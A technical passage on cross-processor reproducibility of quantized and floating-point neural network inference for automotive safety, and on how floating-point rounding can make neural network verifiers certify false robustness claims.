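| Shin | A53 and A76 | Label | 1000/1000 | 965/1000 |
| Shin | A53 and x86 Core i9 | Label | 1000/1000 | 961/1000 |
| Shin | A76 and x86 Core i9 | Label | 1000/1000 | 958/1000 |
| Shin | Jetson GPU and A78AE | Label | 1000/1000 | 961/1000 |
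| Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra | A53, A72 and A76, default provider | Bytes | 1000/1000 | 1000/1000 |
| Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra | Default provider and XNNPACK, both on A76 | Bytes | 0/1000 | 1000/1000 |
| Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra | A76 and A72, two larger networks | Bytes | Not measured | 500/500 for each network |

Shin concludes that int8 predictions agree exactly when two processors share an integer kernel and disagree on about 4% of images otherwise. The evidence for exact agreement comes from a single pair, though. It doesn't seem to matter how different the chips are, since the CPU and GPU agreed about as often as two CPUs with different kernels. A DEEPX accelerator and its host CPU agreed on 939 images, but the DEEPX compiler set its own quantization scales, so that figure also reflects the difference in scales.

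In the other study, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra ran the larger networks, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2, in TensorFlow Lite with XNNPACK. The A76 has an instruction, SDOT, that adds four int8 products to a 32-bit accumulator in one step. The A72 lacks it and uses a longer sequence of older instructions. ResNet50V2 ran five times faster in int8 than in float32 on the A76 but no faster on the A72, which supports the assumption that the two chips ran different code. On a subset of 50 images, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra also compared every intermediate tensor, 109 in one network and 156 in the other, and found no difference between the chips.

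One of their explanations is less convincing. When they rounded only the input of the small network to an 8-bit grid and left the rest in floating point, the first convolution gave identical output under both providers. They infer that any convolution with inputs on such a grid gives the same output whichever kernel runs. But the inputs were 8-bit pixels scaled to between 0 and 1, so they were already on almost the same grid. Their products with floating-point weights also still need rounding. The added operators may instead have changed which kernel ran. The result for the fully quantized network doesn't depend on their explanation, because integer sums are exact.

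### Which of the results really conflict

The float32 results are compatible. Shin calls the float32 predictions "bit-identical" but compared only labels, which can match even when the outputs differ. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra also found no changed labels in float32, although every output differed between providers, with an average of 15 of 23 mantissa bits in common.

The conflict is harder to dismiss in int8, because different labels imply different bytes. The saturating 16-bit instruction described in the previous section may explain the differences in the two pairs that include the x86 chip. Whether a sum saturates depends on which products the kernel pairs up, so two kernels can get different accumulators from the same inputs. Shin's Core i9 lacks the newer VNNI instructions that avoid the problem. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra attribute diverging int8 results on x86 to saturation,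 but they tested no x86 processor. Shin didn't inspect the accumulators, so saturation in Shin's experiment is possible but unconfirmed.

Saturation can't explain why the A53 and the A76 disagreed on 35 of Shin's images but on none in Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra's study. Both are ARM cores, and the ARM kernels examined in that study have no saturating step. The two cores almost certainly ran different kernels in Shin's tests, because int8 was 1.8 times faster than float32 on the A76 but 1.7 times slower on the A53. In Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra's tests, int8 was 1.3 to 1.5 times faster on both. They also found that a closely related ONNX Runtime release used generic kernels on every ARM chip. Their small network may therefore have run the same integer code on both cores, which would fit Shin's rule.

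The 35 disagreements in Shin's study could come from the A53's kernel, from the older ONNX Runtime release it ran (1.17.1) or from both, because no other processor ran that release. Shin argues that versions don't matter, because float32 labels agreed across all of them and because the A78AE and the A76 agreed in int8 despite running 1.23.2 and 1.28.0. But matching float32 labels are weak evidence about integer code, and neither of those two processors ran 1.17.1. Running one release on the A53 and a processor it disagreed with, then comparing the int8 tensors layer by layer, would probably identify the cause.

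The rule also needs qualifying, because the A72 and A76 cores used different multiplication routines and their outputs still matched in every byte. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra prove that the two routines compute the same accumulator for any layer of realistic size. The proof doesn't cover requantization, but both routines come from XNNPACK, and the matching int8 tensors show that their requantization gave the same results on the tested images. So two kernels can multiply and add differently and still give the same output, provided that nothing saturates or overflows and that they rescale in the same way.

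### Rescaling as the source of the difference

The most direct evidence on rescaling comes from language models. Chen (2026), in *The Integer Alibi*, swapped one int8 GPU kernel for another in the same software on the same graphics card. Each kernel reproduced its own output exactly, but the two did not generate the same text for any of the 64 test prompts. Chen then gave both kernels identical int8 inputs and weights, one layer at a time. In the smaller model, 188 of 196 layers gave different outputs. Only about five values in a million differed, and never by more than one step of bfloat16, the output format.

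The sums in those layers were too small to overflow the accumulators, so both kernels must have computed the same integer sum. The difference had to arise afterwards, when each kernel multiplied the sum by an activation scale and a weight scale and rounded the result. Either order of multiplication is legitimate, but the order can change the rounded result. Suppose the sum is 160, the scales are 0.37 and 0.29, and the processor keeps three significant digits. Multiplying by one scale at a time gives 59.2 and then 17.168, which rounds to 17.2. Multiplying the scales together first gives 0.1073, which rounds to 0.107, and 160 × 0.107 = 17.12, which rounds to 17.1.

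In binary arithmetic, multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent and normally causes no rounding, so the order no longer matters. When Chen replaced all the scales with powers of two, the outputs of every layer matched exactly. A follow-up paper, *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (Chen, 2026), recomputed the int8 weights for the new scales. The two kernels then produced identical text for all eight test prompts at each of three model sizes. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, changed by between −0.28% and +0.48%.

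This remedy failed in the one test between different physical processors, although it looks easy to apply in vehicles. Shin forced every scale in ResNet-50 to a power of two, requantized the weights and compared the x86 chip with the A76 again. Agreement fell from 958 images to 919 when the scales were rounded to the nearest power of two, and to 869 when they were rounded up. Shin's explanation is that the two kernels don't treat a power of two as the same exact shift, and that coarser scales enlarge the resulting error.

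That explanation may be incomplete. If both chips had the same accumulators and rounded to the nearest integer after an exact shift, their outputs could differ only on ties, and Shin found no increase in near-ties that would account for the drop. So either one kernel rescales in an unexpected way, another operation rounds differently (such as the average over 49 positions at the end of ResNet-50), or the accumulators already differ. Saturation on the x86 chip could make the accumulators differ, but it should be rarer when the scales are rounded up, because the stored integers are then smaller, and that version agreed least. Comparing the raw accumulators would show which explanation is right.

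### Comparing the outputs of redundant computers

Some automotive architectures run a safety function on two computers and compare the results, so that a fault in one becomes visible. If both run an int8 network with different kernels, healthy computers will sometimes disagree. At Shin's rate of 42 disagreements per 1,000 images, a camera at 30 frames per second would trigger more than one false alarm per second. Road video may behave differently from unrelated photographs, but a comparator with anything like that rate is useless. Designers have three main alternatives:

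| Design | What a mismatch indicates | What the comparison misses | Diversity given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact comparison, same engine on the same type of chip | A hardware fault or corrupted data | Any design error that both share | Chip, compiler and kernels |
| Exact comparison, separately written kernels for one arithmetic specification | A fault, or an error in either implementation | Errors in the specification or the trained network | Scales, rounding and number formats |
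| Comparison within a tolerance, different kernels | A difference larger than normal rounding | Faults that stay within the tolerance | Little, if the network is the same |

Shin points out that identical kernels defeat the purpose of using different chips. That is true of the first design, but the agreement between the A72 and the A76 suggests that the second design is feasible, at least on CPUs. The second design requires control over requantization, which vendors of neural accelerators may not offer. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* (LiteRT was formerly called TensorFlow Lite) allows hardware implementations to deviate slightly and gives no hard guarantees.

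Using the same arithmetic on both computers also sacrifices less protection than it may seem, because two computers running the same trained network will mostly miss the same pedestrians, whatever their rounding rules. Protecting against these shared errors requires a different network or a different sensor.

It is hard to choose a tolerance that separates faulty kernels from healthy ones. Chen injected deliberate faults into a reference version of the language model's layers and checked whether a tolerance of one bfloat16 step would catch them. It caught none of the five kinds of rescaling fault, because each moved an output by at most one step. A separate check that requires exact equality under power-of-two scales caught one of them, truncation in place of rounding. Another of the five was the other legitimate order of multiplication, so no threshold could have separated all the faulty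 kernels from the healthy ones. Chen withdrew an earlier claim that passing such checks makes two kernels interchangeable. The same tolerance caught most cases in which the two kernels received different inputs, since those moved outputs by 68 to 35,571 steps. A wide tolerance can therefore still be useful for detecting gross faults.

Yao and colleagues developed two kinds of error threshold for checking the work of untrusted cloud providers. They derived worst-case rounding bounds for each operation, which never reject a correct result, and set other thresholds from typical differences measured between GPUs. The measured thresholds were 100 to 1,000 times tighter. In a vehicle, a measured threshold detects smaller faults, but it may reject a healthy computer on an input unlike those used for calibration.

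Comparing only the labels is a poor choice, because a tiny difference in scores can change the label when the margin is small. If a proved bound $\varepsilon$ limits how far any score can differ between the two computers, the margin between two classes can differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. When the first computer's top class leads every other class by more than $2\varepsilon$, the second computer must output the same label, so a different label is evidence of a fault. With int8 scores that differ by at most one step, a lead of three steps is enough. For smaller leads, the comparator should treat the result as undecided and let the vehicle respond cautiously.

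### What automotive safety requires

ISO 26262 sets no numerical tolerance for neural networks and does not require different processors to produce bit-identical outputs. Its requirements are more general, and the engineer has to turn them into criteria for a particular network.

Under the standard, developers should test in an environment that resembles the target and analyze any differences that could affect the results. The standard also lists back-to-back testing, in which developers run the same inputs through a model and its code and compare the outputs. An int8 test on a workstation is therefore weak evidence of how a network will behave on a vehicle accelerator until someone has compared the outputs of both machines on the same inputs.

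Configuration management must let developers identify each released build and reproduce it under known conditions. They therefore need to archive the engine file, the compiler and its settings, the timing cache and the calibration images. *Why can 2 times 3 sometimes equal 7 with Android's Neural Network* (2021) argues that auditors investigating an accident need to replay the car's decisions exactly, which requires a record of every driver version.

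The main requirement for redundant channels is independence. Developers may split a safety requirement between two channels so that each can meet a lower ASIL, but they must show that a single cause is unlikely to make both fail. One way to compare the channels is to require their outputs to match bit for bit, but this usually means they share code, which developers must then include in the analysis of common causes.

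### A test procedure

The following procedure combines precautions from these studies. It assumes that the engineer has the arithmetic specification and a reference implementation of it.

1. **Record what runs.** Note the engine's hash, the runtime and driver versions, the number of cores and the kernels or provider that the runtime reports having used. Use the same software release on both devices where possible. Otherwise, test each release on one device first.
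2. **Fix the inputs.** Preprocess each image once, store the result and check its hash on every device. In Shin's tests, a different way of resizing and cropping changed accuracy by 1.07 percentage points, about nine times the effect of quantization.
3. **Test each device against itself.** Repeat the same inputs within a session, after restarts, under heavy load and in different batch positions. Then rebuild the engine several times and repeat the comparison.
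4. **Compare the devices byte by byte.** If the outputs differ, find the first layer that differs. Unequal accumulators point to saturation, overflow or different stored weights. Equal accumulators followed by unequal int8 values point to requantization.
5. **Include difficult inputs.** Add images with small margins, and values that produce rounding ties, reach the clamping limits or push pairs of products beyond 16 bits. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) likewise notes that numerical differences become visible when they change the leading class, and are harmless when the margin is large.
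6. **Check that the test can fail.** Change one scale, one rounding rule and one input value, each in a separate run, and confirm that the comparison detects it. Chen's original checks passed on every kernel, but the follow-up showed that several rescaling faults would have passed too.
7. **Report more than labels.** Give the number of outputs that differ, the largest difference in steps and the margins of the images whose labels changed. Repeat the whole procedure after any change to the engine, runtime or driver.

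Two processors that agree on every test input may still disagree on rare others. If $n$ randomly chosen inputs produce no disagreements, the 95% upper limit on the true disagreement rate is about $3/n$. For 1,000 images that limit is 0.3%, or roughly one disagreement every 11 seconds at 30 frames per second. Ruling out disagreement for every input requires a proof that the two programs compute the same function.

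## How floating-point rounding makes verifiers certify false claims

Even if two vehicle computers provably calculate the same function, the verifier may have analyzed a different function. For floating-point networks, this can make a "proved" result false. Researchers have found inputs that violate properties well-known verifiers had reported as proved.

### One sum, two answers

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant bits, 24 in single precision (32-bit) and 53 in double precision (64-bit). Single precision can represent every whole number up to $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, but the processor rounds $2^{24} + 1$ back to $2^{24}$, so the 1 is lost. Double precision has the same limit at $2^{53}$, the number in the earlier example.

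| Sum, from left to right | Single precision | Double precision | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The numbers don't have to be this large. In single precision, 1,000 + 0.00001 − 1,000 also gives 0.

Suppose a network's output is one of these sums. A verifier can make a false claim about it in three ways:

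- Rounding inside the verifier. The chip calculates $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ and gets 1, the exact result. The verifier's own software adds the terms in the other order, gets 0, and reports that the output never exceeds 0.5. This claim is false even of the idealized model.
- Rounding in the network that the verifier ignores. The verifier calculates exactly, gets 1, and reports that the output always exceeds 0.5. This is true of the idealized model, but the chip calculates $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ and gets 0.
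- An execution order or precision that the verifier did not assume. The verifier models rounding in double precision and correctly finds that $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 1. The chip uses single precision and gets 0.

More careful arithmetic in the verifier prevents only the verifier's own rounding errors. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found such an error in a tool based on Lipschitz constants. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the margin can change as the input moves, and the tool certifies an input if the margin exceeds the constant times the radius of the region. For networks with very small weights, rounding made the tool calculate a constant of 0, so it would certify any input with a positive margin, whatever the radius. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement that uses exact fractions and has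 a machine-checked proof, but they acknowledge that some floating-point problems remain because the network itself still rounds.

Numerical errors other than rounding can also make verifiers certify false claims. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that a common algorithm for computing Lipschitz constants approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the constant too small and the certified region too large.

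### The first demonstrations

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes the MILP encoding described earlier to the commercial solver Gurobi. They trained small convolutional networks to be robust on two standard image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). Then they searched for the images on which a proof would be most fragile, starting from 32 test images in each set:

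1. They dimmed the image until MIPVerify only just reported it as robust. Scaling the brightness by a further ten-millionth would have changed the answer.
2. They used the verifier to find the image in the permitted region with almost the smallest margin.
3. They made random changes of up to 0.0000002 to that image's pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, and looked for a version that the real PyTorch program misclassified.

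Each pixel could change by up to 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR10. Jia and Rinard repeated the search for five implementations of convolution on CPUs and GPUs and found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 resulting cases. Winograd convolution, which runs faster but has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. An inference compiler that picks kernels by speed might well choose Winograd.

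These counterexamples don't fully show why MIPVerify certified false claims. It doesn't model PyTorch's rounding, but its solver, Gurobi, also calculates in floating point, so some of the claims may have been false even for the idealized network without rounding.

The incomplete verifier CROWN did better. It proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the dimmed ones, because its looser bounds happened to cover the rounding error. Jia and Rinard could make it certify a false claim only with a network they had built for that purpose.

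*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates a much larger error in MIPVerify. It uses small networks whose output depends on a sum like the ones above, with large terms between $2^{54}$ and $2^{70}$. The network adds the small term last and gets the right result. The MILP solver inside the verifier rearranges the calculation by its own rules, which are often proprietary, and loses the small term to rounding. MIPVerify reported that all inputs get the same label, although about half of them get the other one. The error occurred with each of three solvers (Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK) and all 8,500 combinations of settings.

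The team then added such a sum to an ordinary MNIST classifier, so that a small change to any image would switch the network to wrong labels. Every test image now had a counterexample in its permitted region, and the correct verification result was an error rate of 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the original classifier. Zombori and colleagues also tried other verifiers, in what they call preliminary measurements:

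| Verifier | Result | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Neurify | "Safe" for all 1,000 images | Unsafe |
| nnenum | "Safe" for 180 of 980 images, undecided for the rest | Unsafe |
| RefinePoly | "Safe" for 33 of 980 images, undecided for the rest | Unsafe |
| ReluVal | Not misled by the small network; could not run the MNIST classifier | Unsafe |

Neurify's result may come from a programming fault, since its bounds included infinite and undefined values. RefinePoly's result is more worrying because the tool combines an MILP solver with DeepPoly, which its developers describe as sound for floating point, and the combination was still unsound. ReluVal succeeded but may still be unsound, because it widens its intervals by a fixed constant, whatever the actual rounding error. Zombori and colleagues think another network could probably exploit this.

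A proposed defence is to change every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%, but the large terms no longer cancelled exactly. Such a change disables the hidden behaviour in about half of cases. In a test where the behaviour survived, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of the images. Any approval must then apply to the changed weights, and the defence works only against this type of sum.

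### Why rigorous intervals can miss the deployed output

The usual remedy for rounding inside a verifier is interval arithmetic with outward rounding. After every operation, the verifier rounds the interval's lower end down and its upper end up, so the interval always contains the exact result. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) used this method in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* to calculate certified regions for random linear classifiers, and the success rate of their own attack fell from around 50% to zero.

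Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, two of whom had worked on the MIPVerify attack, proved in 2025 that such intervals are not enough for a deployed network. Szász and colleagues distinguish *theoretical soundness*, in which the verifier's bounds contain the exact output, from *practical soundness*, in which they contain every output that the deployed program can produce. In the earlier notation for the set of possible outputs, the verifier must prove that

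$$r(x; \theta, \mathcal{E}) \subseteq S \quad \text{for every } x \in D$$

A theoretically sound verifier can still compute bounds that exclude the deployed chip's output. For example, a verifier summing $2^{53}$, 1 and $-2^{53}$ might add the two large terms first, getting exactly 0 and then the interval [1, 1]. Outward rounding doesn't widen this interval because both additions are exact. A chip that first adds 1 to $2^{53}$ rounds the result back to $2^{53}$ and outputs 0, which is outside the interval.

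If the verifier had used the chip's order, its first step would have given $[2^{53}, 2^{53} + 2]$ and its second $[0, 2]$, which contains both answers. In general, interval arithmetic covers the deployed output if it follows the program's order and uses the program's precision for each operation, because a rounded result always lies between the exact result rounded down and the exact result rounded up. A verifier may therefore cover the chip's result by luck if it adds the terms in a suitable order.

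A verifier can also certify a false claim when it computes in a different precision from the chip. For $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, interval arithmetic in double precision gives [1, 1], which excludes the single-precision output of 0. Interval arithmetic in single precision gives [0, 2], which includes it, but whoever sets up the verifier has to know that the chip uses single precision.

If the chip's order is unknown or varies from run to run, it would be convenient if one well-chosen order always gave an interval wide enough for all the others. Szász and colleagues show that the common ways of sorting the terms don't achieve this. A few terms are enough to defeat each rule, as these examples in double precision show, with $L = 2^{53}$:

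| Sorting rule | Sorted sum | Verifier's interval | Another order | Chip's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing value | $-L + 1 + L$ | [1, 1] | $L + 1 - L$ | 0 |
| Decreasing value | $L - 1 - L$ | [−1, −1] | $-L - 1 + L$ | 0 |
| Increasing size | $1 + 1 + L - L$ | [2, 2] | $L + 1 + 1 - L$ | 0 |
| Decreasing size | $L - L + 1$ | [1, 1] | $L + 1 - L$ | 0 |

None of the sorted sums needs any rounding, so the verifier gets no warning that another order would give a different result.

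Trying every order is impractical for a real layer. There are 34,459,425 ways to add just ten terms in pairs, and a convolution can add thousands of products for each output. Szász and colleagues conjecture that finding the exact worst order is NP-hard, which would mean that no efficient algorithm for it is likely to exist. A verifier could instead use a cruder error bound that holds for all orders. For the three terms above, the standard bound gives an interval of about [−3, 5], which contains every possible output but may be too wide to prove a true property.

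To test existing tools, Szász and colleagues built MNIST networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Depending on the environment, the same network classified either 98.11% or 0.11% of the test images correctly. Random guessing would get about 10% right, so ordinary numerical noise can't explain the lower figure. All ten configurations of well-known verifiers they ran missed both the network that responds to precision and the hardest of the cases that depend on order.

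In such a case, a verifier may correctly compute bounds that hold in one environment while the network runs in another. Testing the network on a workstation may not expose the problem, because the workstation may never use the order of operations that triggers the wrong behaviour.

### Whether trained networks are at risk

The most dramatic of these failures occur in networks designed to fail. Ordinary training does not favor two enormous terms that cancel exactly, and the usual methods discourage large weights. Zombori and colleagues' own measurements support this reasoning. When they changed every weight of the ordinary MNIST classifier by up to one part in a million, MIPVerify's answer stayed the same for every test image.

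Jia and Rinard used normally trained networks, but they dimmed each image until the proof was about to fail. Their counterexamples also depend on pixel changes of 0.0000002, whereas one step of an 8-bit camera is about 0.004. The network could not receive such an image from a camera unless later processing created the difference.

Jin and colleagues come closest to answering the objection, because they found false certificates for a normally trained network and unaltered test images. They changed each image in small steps until its label changed, then ran the verifier on the region around the original image that reached exactly that far. None of these regions was safe, because each included the image whose label had changed. An MILP verifier still certified the regions for 1,531 of 9,671 images (15.8%). The verifier β-CROWN did so for 53 of 2,078 (2.6%), on a tiny network with one hidden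 neuron and weights restricted to positive values.

These percentages are weak evidence of how often a proof would be false in normal use, because an engineer chooses the region in advance and its edge will rarely coincide with the point where the label changes. The percentages may also be too high even for this test. Jin and colleagues measured the distance between images in floating point, so some of the counterexamples may lie slightly outside the region. When they repeated the attack on linear classifiers trained on MNIST, using a rigorous upper limit on the distance, the highest success rate fell from 23.24% to 0.16%. They did not repeat it for the neural networks. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports false certificates for trained networks only in regions far too small to matter.

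A rough calculation shows why false certifications should be rare. If rounding can change a margin by at most 0.000001, and the smallest margin in each certified region is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across regions, then about one certified region in a million is at risk. The real rate depends on the network, and none of these experiments measured it for a network used in a vehicle.

The objection is largely right about how often this happens, at least for single-precision networks from a trusted source. But a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim of soundness. A safety argument that relies on errors being small needs evidence of how small they are, and a verifier that ignores the deployed arithmetic doesn't provide it.

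The objection is also weaker in some situations carmakers are likely to face. Half precision, a 16-bit format, rounds about 8,000 times more coarsely than single precision. In 8-bit integer networks, the error can easily exceed the margin without any attacker, as the two-weight example showed. A carmaker may also get a network from a supplier or start from downloaded weights. Jia and Rinard point out that someone who knows a verifier will decide whether the network is accepted has a reason to manipulate the network.

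Adding a small allowance, for example by verifying a region of 0.1 per pixel and claiming only 0.09999, does not guarantee that the claim is true. Jia and Rinard reject this as a general solution, and so do Jin and colleagues, who say that it is easy to construct a linear classifier that still has counterexamples after the certified radius shrinks by 0.1. A modest allowance would probably cover the rounding error in an ordinary network, but the engineer needs a proved upper limit on the error to know how large the allowance should be.

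### Questions to ask before relying on "proved"

1. **Which function does the claim concern?** The answer should name the number format, the rounding rule and the order of operations, or state that the claim covers every order. Jia and Rinard recommend that developers of sound verifiers list their requirements for the inference program explicitly.

2. **What arithmetic does the verifier use for its own calculations?** In the descriptions that Kaulen and colleagues collected from competitors, α,β-CROWN runs in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point, while PyRAT's team says that its tool maintains floating-point soundness. Ask whether such a statement also covers rounding in the deployed network, since it may concern only the verifier.

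3. **Does the guarantee include every component?** RefinePoly shows the danger of adding an external solver. Some verifiers also merge neighbouring layers to save time, and so analyze weights that the chip never uses.

4. **How do you know which order and precision the chip uses?** Vendor documentation may not say. Yao and colleagues mention FPRev, a tool that works out the order of additions by measurement. Check for Winograd convolution and fused multiply-add as well, and repeat the check whenever the kernels change.

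5. **How large is the proved margin?** The tool should report the number as well as the verdict. A proved margin of 0.3 leaves far more room for rounding than one of 0.0000001.

6. **What does the verifier report when a calculation breaks down?** An infinite or undefined bound should lead to "unknown", never to "safe".

7. **Who supplied the weights?** If they came from outside, look for unusually large values and for large terms that cancel. Repeating the verification after tiny random changes to the weights can expose one known attack, but passing this test doesn't rule out others.

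8. **How has anyone tested the verifier's soundness?** Agreement with other tools is weak evidence, because they may share the same assumptions. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 networks with 206 known counterexamples that the usual search methods fail to find. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. It is a useful test for programming errors, but it was not designed to vary the order or precision of the arithmetic, so a verifier could pass it and still be wrong about the chip.

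## Verifying the network as it executes in floating point

A few verifiers account for rounding on the chip. They matter for any part of a vehicle's network that stays in floating point, such as the transformer half of the detector, which DEEPX's compiler left on the host CPU in 32-bit format (float32). They also matter for whole models that run in float16 or bfloat16, the two common 16-bit formats.

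### How far a rounded sum can be from the exact one

Write $\mathrm{fl}(x \circ y)$ for the chip's result when it adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers. The standard model of rounding, which Murray uses, is

$$\mathrm{fl}(x \circ y) = (x \circ y)(1 + e) + \eta, \qquad |e| \leq u, \quad |\eta| \leq a$$

The *unit roundoff* $u$ is $2^{-p}$ for a format with $p$ significant bits. The term $\eta$ accounts for rounding error in subnormal results, which are very close to zero and have fewer significant bits than usual. Their relative error can be large, but their absolute error is at most $a$, half the smallest positive number in the format. Additions and subtractions don't need $\eta$. The model assumes that nothing overflows.

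Most of a layer's work consists of dot products, $w_1z_1 + \dots + w_nz_n$. Each product gains one factor $(1+e)$ from the multiplication and another from every addition it passes through. There are $n-1$ additions, so no product gains more than $n$ factors, and together these change it by at most a fraction $\gamma_n = (1+u)^n - 1$. Therefore

$$|\mathrm{fl}(w \cdot z) - w \cdot z| \leq \gamma_n \sum_j |w_j z_j| + (1+\gamma_n)\,n\,a$$

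The argument doesn't depend on the order of the additions, so the bound holds for every order. While $nu$ is small, $\gamma_n$ is roughly $nu$. The table gives $\gamma_n$ for a dense layer with 512 inputs and for the 3×3 convolution over 512 channels from the section on specifications, which adds 4,608 products:

| Format | Significant bits | $u$ | $\gamma_{512}$ | $\gamma_{4608}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
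| float32 | 24 | 0.00000006 | 0.00003 | 0.0003 |
| float16 | 11 | 0.0005 | 0.28 | 8.5 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 0.004 | 6.4 | 63 million |

In float16, the worst-case error bound for summing 4,608 products is 8.5 times the sum of their absolute values, which is too loose to be useful. Actual errors are usually far smaller, as Yao and colleagues found on GPUs, because rounding errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

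The table assumes that the chip also adds in the 16-bit format. Many accelerators multiply float16 values but add the products in float32. A product of two 11-bit numbers has at most 22 significant bits, so float32 normally holds it exactly. The remaining error comes from the float32 additions and one final rounding to float16. For 512 products, adding in float32 reduces the error bound from 28% to about 0.05%. The accumulator format therefore matters more to the proof than the weight format, and the arithmetic specification should include it.

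### Bound propagation in the chip's order

An engineer who knows the order of additions can compute a tighter bound than one that covers every order. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) defines an order as a list of pairs. Applying the first pair $(i, j)$ removes entries $i$ and $j$ from the numbers being added and puts their rounded sum at the front. Each later pair gives positions in the shortened list, and the process repeats until one number is left. A verifier can apply the same pairs to intervals instead of numbers, rounding each interval outward in the chip's format.

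*Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) defines interval analysis directly on floating-point numbers, so the resulting intervals contain every output of the floating-point network.

*On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026) uses a small example to show that the order of addition can matter even when no large terms cancel. In double precision, $(2^{53} + 1) + 1$ gives $2^{53}$, because rounding removes each 1 separately, while $(1 + 1) + 2^{53}$ gives $2^{53} + 2$. Interval arithmetic in the first order gives $[2^{53}, 2^{53} + 4]$, which contains both answers. In the second order, it gives only the single number $2^{53} + 2$, which excludes $2^{53}$.

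A carmaker that writes its own kernels can choose an order that makes the proof easier. *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference* (2024) considers four ways of adding that are simple to build in hardware:

- Naive summation adds one term at a time.
- Pairwise summation adds neighbours, then adds the sums of neighbours, and so on.
- Kahan summation keeps a running estimate of the lost part and adds it back.
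- Exact summation uses a fixed-point accumulator wide enough to lose nothing.

With pairwise summation, each of the 4,608 products passes through at most 13 additions, so the same argument gives a float16 error bound of 0.7% instead of 850%. With exact summation, the order of the additions does not affect the result.

Plain interval bounds become too wide in deep networks, and the tighter methods don't follow the chip's order of operations. CROWN and DeepPoly substitute linear expressions backwards through the network, which regroups the terms, so they need an explicit allowance for the chip's rounding.

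GPUPoly is the GPU version of DeepPoly in ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zürich. According to Murray, it uses outward-rounded intervals for its own calculations. To cover rounding in the network, it also widens every product by one unit in the last place, the gap to the next floating-point number. It adds no such allowance for the network's additions, because the analysis performs additions in the same format and rounds them outward.

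GPUPoly's developers say that the result holds for any order of additions, and Murray takes this as given. The claim needs checking because the allowance for each product is fixed, while the error from additions can grow with their number. For example, a chip that adds $2^{53}$, a hundred 1s and $-2^{53}$ from left to right in double precision loses every 1 and returns 0. An analysis that cancels the large terms first gets an interval of about [97, 103], which excludes 0 even with the widened products. Trained networks rarely contain such sums, but until someone proves the claim, engineers should rely on GPUPoly only for orders that match its own.

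### Adding a rounding allowance to a Lipschitz check

Murray's certifier doesn't need to know the order. It starts from the Lipschitz check that Tobler and colleagues had verified formally. Let $m(x)$ be the margin at input $x$, and let $L$ be a constant such that moving the input by a distance $d$ changes the margin by at most $Ld$. Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. If

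$$m(x) > L\varepsilon$$

Distance here means Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. A program can calculate $L$ from the *spectral norm* of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector.

The check works for the idealized model but not directly for the deployed one, because rounding makes the output jump. Suppose a network calculates $1{,}000{,}000 + x - 1{,}000{,}000$ in float32. Near a million, neighbouring float32 numbers are 0.0625 apart. The output is 0 for $x = 0.03124$ and 0.0625 for $x = 0.03126$, so it changes about 3,000 times as much as the input. Inputs closer to the jump give a larger ratio still. (A computer has finitely many inputs, so some constant always exists, but it is too large to be useful.)

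Murray therefore keeps the constant for the idealized model and separately bounds the difference between the two models. Let $\hat m$ be the deployed margin and $x'$ any input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The proof has three steps:

1. The deployed margin at $x'$ is at least the idealized margin at $x'$ minus a rounding bound $E_{\text{ball}}$, which holds for every input in the region.
2. The idealized margin at $x'$ is at least the idealized margin at $x$ minus $L\varepsilon$.
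3. The idealized margin at $x$ is at least the deployed margin at $x$ minus a rounding bound $E_{\text{centre}}$ for that one input.

Together these give the new check:

$$\hat m(x) - L\varepsilon - (E_{\text{centre}} + E_{\text{ball}}) > 0$$

In the opening section's example, the margin $0.34x_1 - 0.31x_2$ is 0.0153 when both inputs are 0.51. A radius of 0.0142 covers the whole square region and gives an $L\varepsilon$ of 0.0065, which leaves 0.0088 for rounding error. Leaving aside the rounding of the weights and inputs themselves, the two rounding bounds add up to 0.00000008 in float32, 0.0007 in float16 and 0.005 in bfloat16. The property still holds in all three formats, but in bfloat16 the bounds take up more than half of the 0.0088.

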